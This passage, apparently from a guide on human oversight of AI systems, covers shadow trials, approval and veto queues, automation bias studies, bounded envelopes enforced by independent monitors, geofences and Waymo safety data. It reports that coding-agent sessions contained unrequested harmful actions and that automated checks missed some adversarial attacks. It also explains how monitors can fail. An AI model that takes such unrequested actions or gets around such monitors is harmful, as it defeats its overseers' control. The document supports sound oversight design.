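
If a section of gas main ruptures once in twenty years on average, a six-month trial has about a one-in-forty chance of including a rupture. A trial on a hundred similar sections would include two or three on average, but few organisations have that many comparable sites. Even a trial that large might not include the worst combinations of events.

Replay, simulation and deliberately difficult inputs can fill part of this gap. The orthopaedic guide calls for stress tests with difficult inputs before a system leaves the silent stage, such as images severely distorted by metal implants or anatomy unlike anything in the training data. The system eventually encounters more rare events in bounded mode, but its wrong decisions then have real effects. The company can reduce that risk by leaving untested conditions outside the envelope.

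Conditions can also change after a trial ends. *Validation is not enough* (2026) followed clinical systems after deployment. One system's AUROC fell from 0.82 at validation to 0.78 after the first six months of use, and another's fell from 0.80 to 0.75. A good shadow trial is evidence only about the months in which it ran, so an organisation needs to keep checking the system in every later mode.

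### Who was right when they disagree

Some disagreements have a clear answer, as when a repair crew finds an intact pipe, but others cannot be settled because the person's action removes the evidence. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery. If the model predicted that a kidney would recover and the surgeons operated, the trial recorded an error by the model, although nobody could know what would have happened without the operation. This standard would penalize a model for being better than the surgeons at avoiding unnecessary surgery.

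Independent experts can judge disputed cases without knowing which decision came from the system, but they may also disagree with each other. *AI as an intervention* (2025) also recommends off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened if people had followed the system's decisions. The records must include cases in which people did what the system would have done. If surgeons have always operated on a certain kind of kidney, the records cannot show how such patients do without surgery.

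A later trial can compare results with and without the system, which avoids having to decide who was right in each case. Penda gave its assistant to about half of its clinicians, and independent physicians rated a sample of the visits. Korom and colleagues found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

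## Supervised mode, in which a person approves or can veto

In supervised mode, a system's decisions can take effect, but a person can still stop them. The protection this gives depends on whether people notice the system's mistakes in time.

### Approval, veto and monitoring

A supervisor may approve each action in advance, veto it before a countdown ends, or monitor the system and stop it if something goes wrong.

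| Arrangement | What the supervisor must know | How long they need | If they do not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | What the system proposes, the evidence for it, and whether conditions have changed since the request | Long enough to check the evidence, while the action waits | Nothing happens |
| Timed veto | The same, and when the countdown ends | Long enough to notice, check and cancel before the countdown ends | The action goes ahead |
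| Monitoring with power to stop | What normal operation looks like, what the system is doing now, and how to stop it safely | Long enough to recognise a problem and stop it before it does serious harm | The system carries on |

When each action needs approval, a slow supervisor delays actions but doesn't let a wrong one through. But a request describes conditions at the time the system made it. If the gas operator approves a valve closure an hour late, the pressure may have recovered, and closing the valve would cut off homes unnecessarily. The company can prevent this by making requests expire, so that the system has to read the sensors again and submit a new request.

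The countdown for a veto has to give the operator time to notice the message, check the sensors and cancel. If noticing the message takes 20 seconds, checking the sensors two minutes and cancelling 10 seconds, the countdown has to last at least 150 seconds. The company could also start the countdown only when the operator presses a button to confirm seeing the message. The countdown then can't run out before anyone has seen the message, but if nobody presses the button, the valve stays open, as it would under approval.

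When monitoring, the supervisor has to recognise from the system's behaviour that something is wrong, because no message prompts them for a decision. Stopping the system halfway through a sequence can also be dangerous, for example after it has closed one valve but before it has opened another that keeps a hospital supplied. The stop button should therefore put the equipment into a known safe condition instead of freezing it in its current state.

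According to *Beyond Automation*, a framework for medical responsibility, a clinician needs sufficient knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge a system's output. A gas operator needs the same things. An operator with the right to veto may still hesitate to use it if managers treat every veto as a mistake.

### How many requests one person can check

Suppose the gas company's system makes 40 requests an hour and each takes two minutes to check. One supervisor can check only 30 an hour, so the backlog grows by 10 every hour. After three hours, 30 requests are waiting and a new one will wait an hour. By the end of an eight-hour shift, the backlog is 80 requests, which would take another 2 hours and 40 minutes to clear.

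Actions that need approval happen later and later, while a veto system lets at least ten actions an hour go ahead without a full check. The supervisor could keep up by spending only 90 seconds on each request and taking no breaks, but the checks would be less thorough, and a manager who looked only at the length of the queue wouldn't notice.

Long waits can also occur when the supervisor has enough time on average, because requests don't arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each takes *s* minutes to check, a standard result in queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

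*W* = *sρ* / 2(1 − *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the share of time the supervisor is busy. With two-minute checks, the average wait is one minute at 15 requests an hour, four minutes at 24, nine minutes at 27 and 29 minutes at 29. A company that wants prompt answers therefore has to leave its supervisors idle for part of the day. During a storm, many requests may come at once, so waits can be longer than the formula predicts. Hiring a second supervisor would make 40 requests an hour manageable, with each supervisor busy two-thirds of the time, but would double the cost of supervision.

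### Complacency and lost skill

Even a supervisor with enough time may stop checking carefully when an automated system is usually right, a problem called automation complacency. If the gas system makes one mistake in 1,000 requests, an operator who spends two minutes checking each request will work for about 33 hours, on average, for each mistake they find.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on this problem in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone does not overcome it. They linked complacency to automation bias, in which people follow a system's wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

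A study of 27 radiologists shows that experience can reduce automation bias without removing it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked the radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

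| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and were wrong more often than a hospital would probably accept. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond to bad advice than of how many errors they would make with a real system.

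Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to recognise a mistake or take over. Lisanne Bainbridge argued this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial process control and aviation. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But operators lose skills they don't use, and they usually have to step in when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than routine work. An operator who has only been watching must also work out the state of the process before acting. Bainbridge added that even a motivated person can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happens.

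She made her case without an experiment, but there is now some evidence from medicine. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After continuous exposure to AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in a smaller share of standard examinations. The study was observational, so something other than AI may have contributed to the fall.

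### How often supervisors catch errors

Training people to be critical of AI does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

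Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better with no advice.

Programmers who supervise AI agents may face many more requests than these doctors did. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask for permission before it runs a command on a user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

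To test how well people review permission requests, a research vendor hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

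Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default in its own product. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a user with something to lose. A gas operator who receives four requests a day and knows that a mistake could kill someone may do much better. Still, the study is strong evidence that a procedure's approval step can stop very little.

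The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action at least as severe as damage to live systems that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so differences in their work could account for part of the gap.

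People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approval to monitoring. The higher rate suggests that many experienced users are still watching, but it doesn't show whether they step in when it matters most. Among users of all experience levels, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32% of interruptions. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

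### When a person improves the result

Supervision can also introduce errors, because a person may overrule a system that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

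The result depended strongly on which was better. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person gave a worse result than the AI alone, by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

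Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. If so, a supervisor's corrections become less valuable as the system improves, and may eventually do more harm than good on average.

Most of these experiments predate the current generation of AI, but the newer evidence is similar. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and combine their results. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand, so errors in selecting papers or extracting numbers could have affected the estimates.

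These averages are not enough to decide whether a dangerous action needs approval. Most measures of performance give every error of the same kind equal weight, but an organisation that supervises a gas main cares most about the worst ones. Suppose an operator wrongly vetoes ten harmless actions in a year and stops one reopening of the main that would have caused an explosion. The vetoes would make decisions less accurate overall, but the company would be right to keep the approval step. To justify that step, it needs evidence that operators catch the rare, serious errors.

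### The false report about a Chinese ship

Approval is especially weak when the supervisor sees only the machine's own account of the evidence. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an incident from spring 2026, during the US war with Iran. An intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning a response.

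*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an incident that one of CNN's sources said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write up this conclusion in the military's usual report format. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

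The account comes from four people whom CNN did not name. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Three senators asked for inspectors general to investigate the incident, along with reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, Iran. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure.

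The chatbot had no authority to act, and people made every decision about the ship. But someone who read only the finished report could check its reasoning, not whether it had identified the cargo correctly. The standard format also gave officers no reason for suspicion, because they were used to trusting reports that looked like this one. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, says that poor analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

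People also caught the error in this case, although very late, by going back to the original intelligence. That suggests supervisors need access to evidence the system has not summarised before they approve an action. For the gas main, the approval screen could show timestamped raw readings from every nearby sensor, including any that contradict the recommendation. If the action can wait, the operator could also telephone a crew near the pipe before approving it.

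Seeing the evidence helps supervisors only if they have the time and will to use it. Keating cites reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that identified bombing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that it was wrong in as many as 10% of cases.

### Remedies and their costs

People can check a machine's answer more independently if they reach their own judgement before seeing it. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this in an online experiment in which 199 participants chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some participants decided first and could then revise their choice, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation immediately,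 but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Forming an independent judgement also takes more time. If it lengthens each check on the gas main from two minutes to five, one supervisor can handle 12 requests an hour instead of 30. The company would need four supervisors to handle 40 requests an hour, which may remove much of the reason for using the system.

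Asking for a person's judgement before showing the AI's result also produces useful records. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the AI turned a correct decision into a wrong one and how often it turned a wrong one into a correct one. The review describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they saw the AI's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. An almost unchanged average can hide corrections and new mistakes that cancel each other out.

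A system can also warn supervisors which answers may be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in using AI worked through six cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and numerical rating for each recommendation, based on three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The method requires several extra models, and if they make the same mistake as the first, a green light gives the doctor another reason to accept a wrong answer.

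An organisation can measure its supervisors' attention by planting test errors among the real requests, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff inspect. In Anthropic's experiment, the vendor did this safely by changing only the text that the testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run anything harmful. On a gas main with 24 requests an hour, one test for every 50 requests would take about eight minutes of an eight-hour shift.

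The company would need many tests to measure precisely how often an operator catches errors. An operator who catches 16 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The planted errors also have to be as subtle as real ones, or the results will overstate how well supervision works. Frequent tests may keep operators alert, but they take attention from real requests, and operators may come to assume that a strange request is only a test.

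Organisations can also ask for fewer approvals and choose more carefully when to ask. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. They may read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, results were better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments differed in other ways that might explain this.

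If an automated check let 36 of the gas system's 40 hourly requests through and sent the other four to the operator, the operator could spend ten minutes on each and have time left. But nobody would review the 36 before they took effect, including any dangerous ones the check missed. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Even after improvements, it missed 7% of a separate set of artificial attacks designed with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to find its weaknesses. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

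None of these methods keeps a supervisor able to do the work without the system. The European Society for Organ Transplantation, in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice, alongside training that maintains hands-on judgement. This is a precaution, and no trial of how much practice people need accompanies it. Practising without the system on real patients or a live gas main risks missing errors it would have caught. A simulator avoids that risk, but the company has to pay for it and find other staff to run the control room while its operators train.

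## Bounded mode, in which the system acts alone within limits

In bounded mode, nobody reviews an action before it takes effect, so protection depends on the limits that the organisation sets beforehand, called the envelope. Car engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself.

### What an envelope limits

For the AI system on the gas main, a company might set these limits:

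| Dimension | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Valves 12 to 19 only | Confines mistakes to one section of pipe |
| Time | Until 30 September | Ends the authority unless someone renews it |
| Kind of action | May close valves but not reopen them | Leaves the more dangerous action to a person |
| Size and rate | One valve at a time, at least ten minutes apart | Gives the operator time to notice a mistake |
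| Total number | Three closures a day | Caps the number of homes that lose their supply |
| Operating conditions | Two independent sensors agree, and the control room is in contact | Prevents action on one faulty reading |

A system allowed to close one valve every ten minutes, with no daily limit, could close 144 in a day. With a daily limit of three but no rate limit, it could close all three within a second, before the operator had read the first report. The daily limit also limits the harm that can build up from small permitted actions.

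An envelope limits where harm can occur, but the system can still take a wrong action inside it. For example, if a power station starts to draw gas, both sensors will accurately show a fall in pressure, and the system may close a valve on an intact pipe without breaking any limit in the table.

The guns that defend warships at close range have the same weakness. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes two, Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which date from the 1970s and use no AI. The crew switches the weapon on and sets the range of speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat. The weapon then fires at anything that matches, including friendly targets.

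A company can test its limits by asking what would happen if every permitted action were wrong. If each valve supplies up to 400 homes and the system may close three valves a day, it could cut off up to 1,200 homes in a day. If the company doesn't have enough crews to visit that many homes, it has reason to permit fewer closures, even if the system is usually right.

### How a monitor enforces the limits

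Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes Simplex, a design that pairs a complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify thoroughly. The complex controller normally runs the equipment, but a monitor switches to the simple one before the equipment reaches a state from which the simple one could not recover.

On the gas main, the AI system would be the complex controller. When it sends a command to close valve 14, the monitor receives the command first. The monitor checks that valve 14 is on the list, that the system has closed fewer than three valves that day, that ten minutes have passed since the last closure, and that both sensors show a drop. If so, it passes the command on. Otherwise it blocks the command and alerts the operator. If the system keeps sending forbidden commands or loses contact with the control room, the monitor puts the equipment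 into its fallback state, which here might mean leaving every valve where it is and returning control to the operator.

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. F-16 fighters have a similar safeguard against pilots' mistakes. A computer continually predicts the aircraft's path, and if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up.

With this design, engineers have to prove that the monitor and the simple controller work. That is much easier than proving that the AI always decides well when the monitor only compares a few readings with fixed numbers.

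The AI system should not check whether its own actions are within its limits, because the error that leads it to propose a bad action may also lead it to approve that action. If it is allowed to close valve 14 but not valve 24, and it mistakes 24 for 14, it will also conclude that it may close the valve. Telling a language model to close no more than three valves a day has the same weakness, since the model has to interpret the instruction and keep count.

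The protection also depends on the monitor failing at different times from the AI. Suppose the AI proposes a forbidden closure once in 1,000 decisions, and the monitor misses one forbidden closure in 1,000. If these errors are independent, one decision in a million leads to a forbidden closure. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the rate could be close to one in 1,000. The monitor needs its own sensors as well as its own software. The AI must also be unable to bypass the monitor or change its settings.

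A simple monitor can enforce only limits it can measure. It can compare a valve number with a list or a position with a map. But to recognise a flooded road, it would need software almost as complex as the system it checks.

### Geofences and the room needed to stop

A geofence limits where a system may operate or have effects. It has to take effect well before the legal boundary, because a moving machine needs room to stop. The distance required is

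*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *e*

where *v* is the speed towards the boundary, *t* the reaction time, *a* the braking rate and *e* the possible error in position.

Suppose a drone flies towards the edge of a field at 15 metres per second, takes one second to react and brakes at 3 metres per second squared. It travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and 37.5 metres while braking, a total of 52.5 metres. If its measured position could be wrong by 5 metres, it must start reacting at least 57.5 metres from the edge to stop before the edge.

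In a square field 200 metres across, this leaves a square 85 metres across, or 18% of the area, where the drone can fly at full speed in any direction. At half speed, the margin shrinks to about 22 metres and the drone can use 61% of the field. A monitor could therefore allow full speed in the middle and lower speeds near the edge.

The calculation assumes that the drone brakes as well as expected. If a tailwind reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared, the margin at full speed grows to about 76 metres. A drone that loses power may not be able to brake at all, so the operator may also need to keep people out of the area just outside the field.

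The system may operate only the valves on a permitted list, but the effects can spread along the gas main. Closing valve 14 could lower the pressure at a hospital several kilometres away. The company has to trace those effects before it puts the valve on the list.

### Self-driving laboratories

The same reasoning applies to temperature, pressure and the movement of robots. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes safeguards for self-driving laboratories, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A language model can write instructions that the equipment accepts but that would overheat a reaction or release a toxic gas.

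The proposal distinguishes the conditions in which a laboratory may operate from a smaller region in which its controls can still keep it within those conditions. For the drone, these are the whole field and the part of it where there is still room to stop. To keep the laboratory in the smaller region, the monitor uses a control barrier function, *h*, which is positive in safe conditions and falls to zero at the limit. A common form of the rule is

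d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*γh*

where *γ* is a constant that engineers choose. The closer the laboratory is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach.

Suppose a reactor must not exceed 80 °C, *h* is the number of degrees below that limit, and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. The temperature may rise by at most *γh* per minute, which is 2 °C a minute at 60 °C and 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C. If the AI requests a rise of 3 °C a minute at 60 °C, the monitor reduces it to 2 °C a minute, the smallest correction that satisfies the rule.

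Before the robots begin an operation, the laboratory also reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and checks the predicted result against the limits. If a step fails, the system aborts and rolls back. Rolling back may work for a robot arm, but it can't separate two chemicals that have already reacted. The barrier's mathematical guarantee depends on accurate sensors, a good model of the reaction, and cooling strong enough to make the correction.

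### Authority that expires

A time-boxed grant is authority that lapses at a set time unless a person renews it. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, recommends time-boxed grants for AI agents used by cybersecurity teams. One such agent removes fraudulent emails from staff mailboxes. It can read every mailbox safely, but it could permanently delete a legitimate message by mistake, so the team decides how freely it may read separately from how freely it may delete. For each workflow, the team also names a person who answers for the agent's actions and lists events that would make the team reconsider the agent's authority before the grant expires. On the gas main, these events could include a new version of the AI or a change to the pipes.

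With an expiry time, the system's authority ends without anyone having to act. Authority that lasts until someone revokes it continues if the manager forgets about it, leaves the company or never hears of a problem. An order to revoke it also has to reach the system, whereas a monitor with its own clock can enforce an expiry time even after losing contact with the control room.

The drawback of expiry dates is that authority may lapse just before the system is needed. If a grant expires at midnight on Sunday and a pipe ruptures two hours later, the operator may be relying on a system that can no longer close the valve. The company can reduce this risk by having grants expire on a weekday morning, warning operators in advance and showing in the control room what the system is currently authorized to do. Whoever renews a grant should also review what the system has done since the last renewal,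 because grants renewed in bulk without review are permanent in practice.

A grant can also expire in the middle of a task, so it needs a margin like the drone's. If a sequence of valve movements normally takes 12 minutes but can take 20, and the grant ends at 18:00, the monitor should not let the system start after 17:40. If the sequence still overruns, stopping it halfway could be dangerous, so the company can allow the system a short period to complete only the steps needed to reach a safe state. The operator receives an alert.

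### The safety record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the fullest record of AI acting alone within set limits. Waymo runs them in defined areas of several US cities. The cars operate at SAE Level 4, though they can request help from remote staff in understanding an unusual situation. They completed 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

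Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares the number of crashes these cars have had, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
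| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from a standard Poisson calculation, which allows for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treats the human rates as exact. The human injury figure includes a correction for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

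Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, had found the same reduction at junctions over the first 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

Other drivers may be responsible for many of the remaining rear-end crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analysed reports from all US operators of automated vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, driverless vehicles hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind (95% range 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two kinds of crash were equally frequent.

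The size of the benefit also depends on how often human drivers have injury crashes in each city. Waymo's cars had between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in its five areas, while the human rate ranged from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction was therefore larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%), although Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher in San Francisco.

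The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, independently compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but with only 64 Waymo crashes, chance variation alone gives a range of about 59% to 75%. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's overall rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure. IIHS could not calculate rates for Waymo's competitors because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

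Empty cars account for part of the difference in injuries, because nobody inside them can be hurt. Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California, Hubbard reports. Jang found that someone was injured in 28% of comparable driverless crashes and 66% of human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless vehicle had a passenger, so empty vehicles explained about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as injury crashes.

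The record covers only some of the conditions a car could face. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Its current cities get little snow, and it also has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

A good record in one city is only partial evidence about another. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examined how much an insurer could learn from Waymo's crashes in four cities. In the method's simplest form, the estimate for a city is

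*Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate)

where *Z* rises towards 1 as local evidence accumulates. Even with 648 crashes over about 116 million miles, *Z* was only 0.12 to 0.46, so the average carried more weight than any city's own record. In a new city, the insurer would have no local record at all. Each software release can also change the risk, which makes older miles less informative. When a company extends a geofence or updates the software, it therefore gives up some of the evidence that supported the old envelope.

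### Failures inside the service area

Crash statistics can miss serious mistakes that happen not to hurt anyone. Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November 2026 (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

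One recall followed eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November in which Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It suspended freeway service over an incident in which a car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock. California, which grants driverless permits in stages, banned the cars from all its freeways because they had repeatedly entered active work zones. Waymo then withdrew from freeways nationwide.

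CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall for the same problem, after cars drove past signs marking the ramps as closed.

Removing freeways from the service replaces a condition the cars misjudged, whether a lane was closed, with a limit that is easy to enforce. A car has to interpret cones, signs and barriers to recognise a closed lane, but it needs only a map to stay off the freeway. However, passengers lose the freeway even when every lane is open, and the cars can still encounter lane closures on ordinary streets, where they are still allowed to drive alone.

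The other recall concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. A geofence couldn't solve this problem because an officer may direct traffic on any street, so the cars have to recognize the signals. Rivers reports that Waymo had corrected the fault with new software before it filed the recall.

It can be hard to tell whether such a correction has worked. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether the new software had fixed the problem in 2,895 cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query...*. Again, Waymo reported no collisions.

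A fleet can injure far fewer people than human drivers do and still break rules that protect children and road workers. An operator needs to count violations as well as crashes, because a violation can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt.

### When stopping is dangerous

Conditions can change after a permitted action has begun. A large gas valve may take two minutes to close, and sensors that agreed at the start may disagree after one minute. If the system stops then, the valve is left half closed. For each action, the company has to decide in advance whether the system should finish the action, reverse it or hold its position. The monitor also has to predict changes in conditions. A drone that is fifteen minutes from home should turn back while the forecast still shows at least fifteen minutes of safe weather.

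A system may also be wrong about whether it is inside its envelope. An allowance of 5 metres covers ordinary errors in position, but a faulty satellite signal could make a drone's reported position wrong by hundreds of metres. The monitor can compare the signal with an independent source, such as ground radar, and treat the drone as outside the envelope whenever the two disagree.

The same caution can block a correct action. A rupture in the gas main might destroy one of the two sensors, and the system would then leave the valve open because it needs both to agree. The operator still has to be ready to close it.

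Stopping is the obvious fallback for many machines, but it can create a new danger. A car that stops in a freeway lane may be hit from behind, and stationary taxis can obstruct traffic, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco. Jang found that in sideswipe collisions between vehicles travelling in the same direction, 65% of the driverless vehicles were stationary, compared with 6% of the human-driven ones. The figures don't show whether stopping caused these collisions, because a car may also stop to avoid one.

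Switching off everything in a chemical reactor would also stop the cooling, and the mixture could overheat. A better fallback is to stop adding ingredients but keep the cooling and stirring running, which requires backup power. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback may be to land at the nearest suitable airfield, and its envelope has to keep one within reach throughout the flight. If a task includes a stage with no safe fallback, blocking the AI's next command will not make the equipment safe. The company needs a person ready to take over during that stage, or it should keep the task outside the envelope.

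## Raising and lowering a system's authority

Promotion means raising a system's authority for one kind of action, and demotion means lowering it. The people who run the system have to decide when its record justifies promotion and when its mistakes justify demotion. Official advice sets no threshold for either, so organisations have to write their own rules.

### What a promotion rule contains

A usable rule specifies the evidence, the threshold it must meet, the person who authorises the change, and the conditions for lowering the system's authority again. On the gas main, the rule might let the system close valves 12 to 19 without approval once operators have corrected no more than 1% of its last 500 requests to close them and the head of operations has authorised the change. If later audits find mistakes in more than 3% of closures, the system must ask for approval again.

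The evidence has to concern one kind of action, because a good record of closing valves gives little information about reopening them. The signature matters because the head of operations may know something that isn't in the numbers, such as that crews will replace half the pipes next month, which would make the record out of date.

### A formula for promotion

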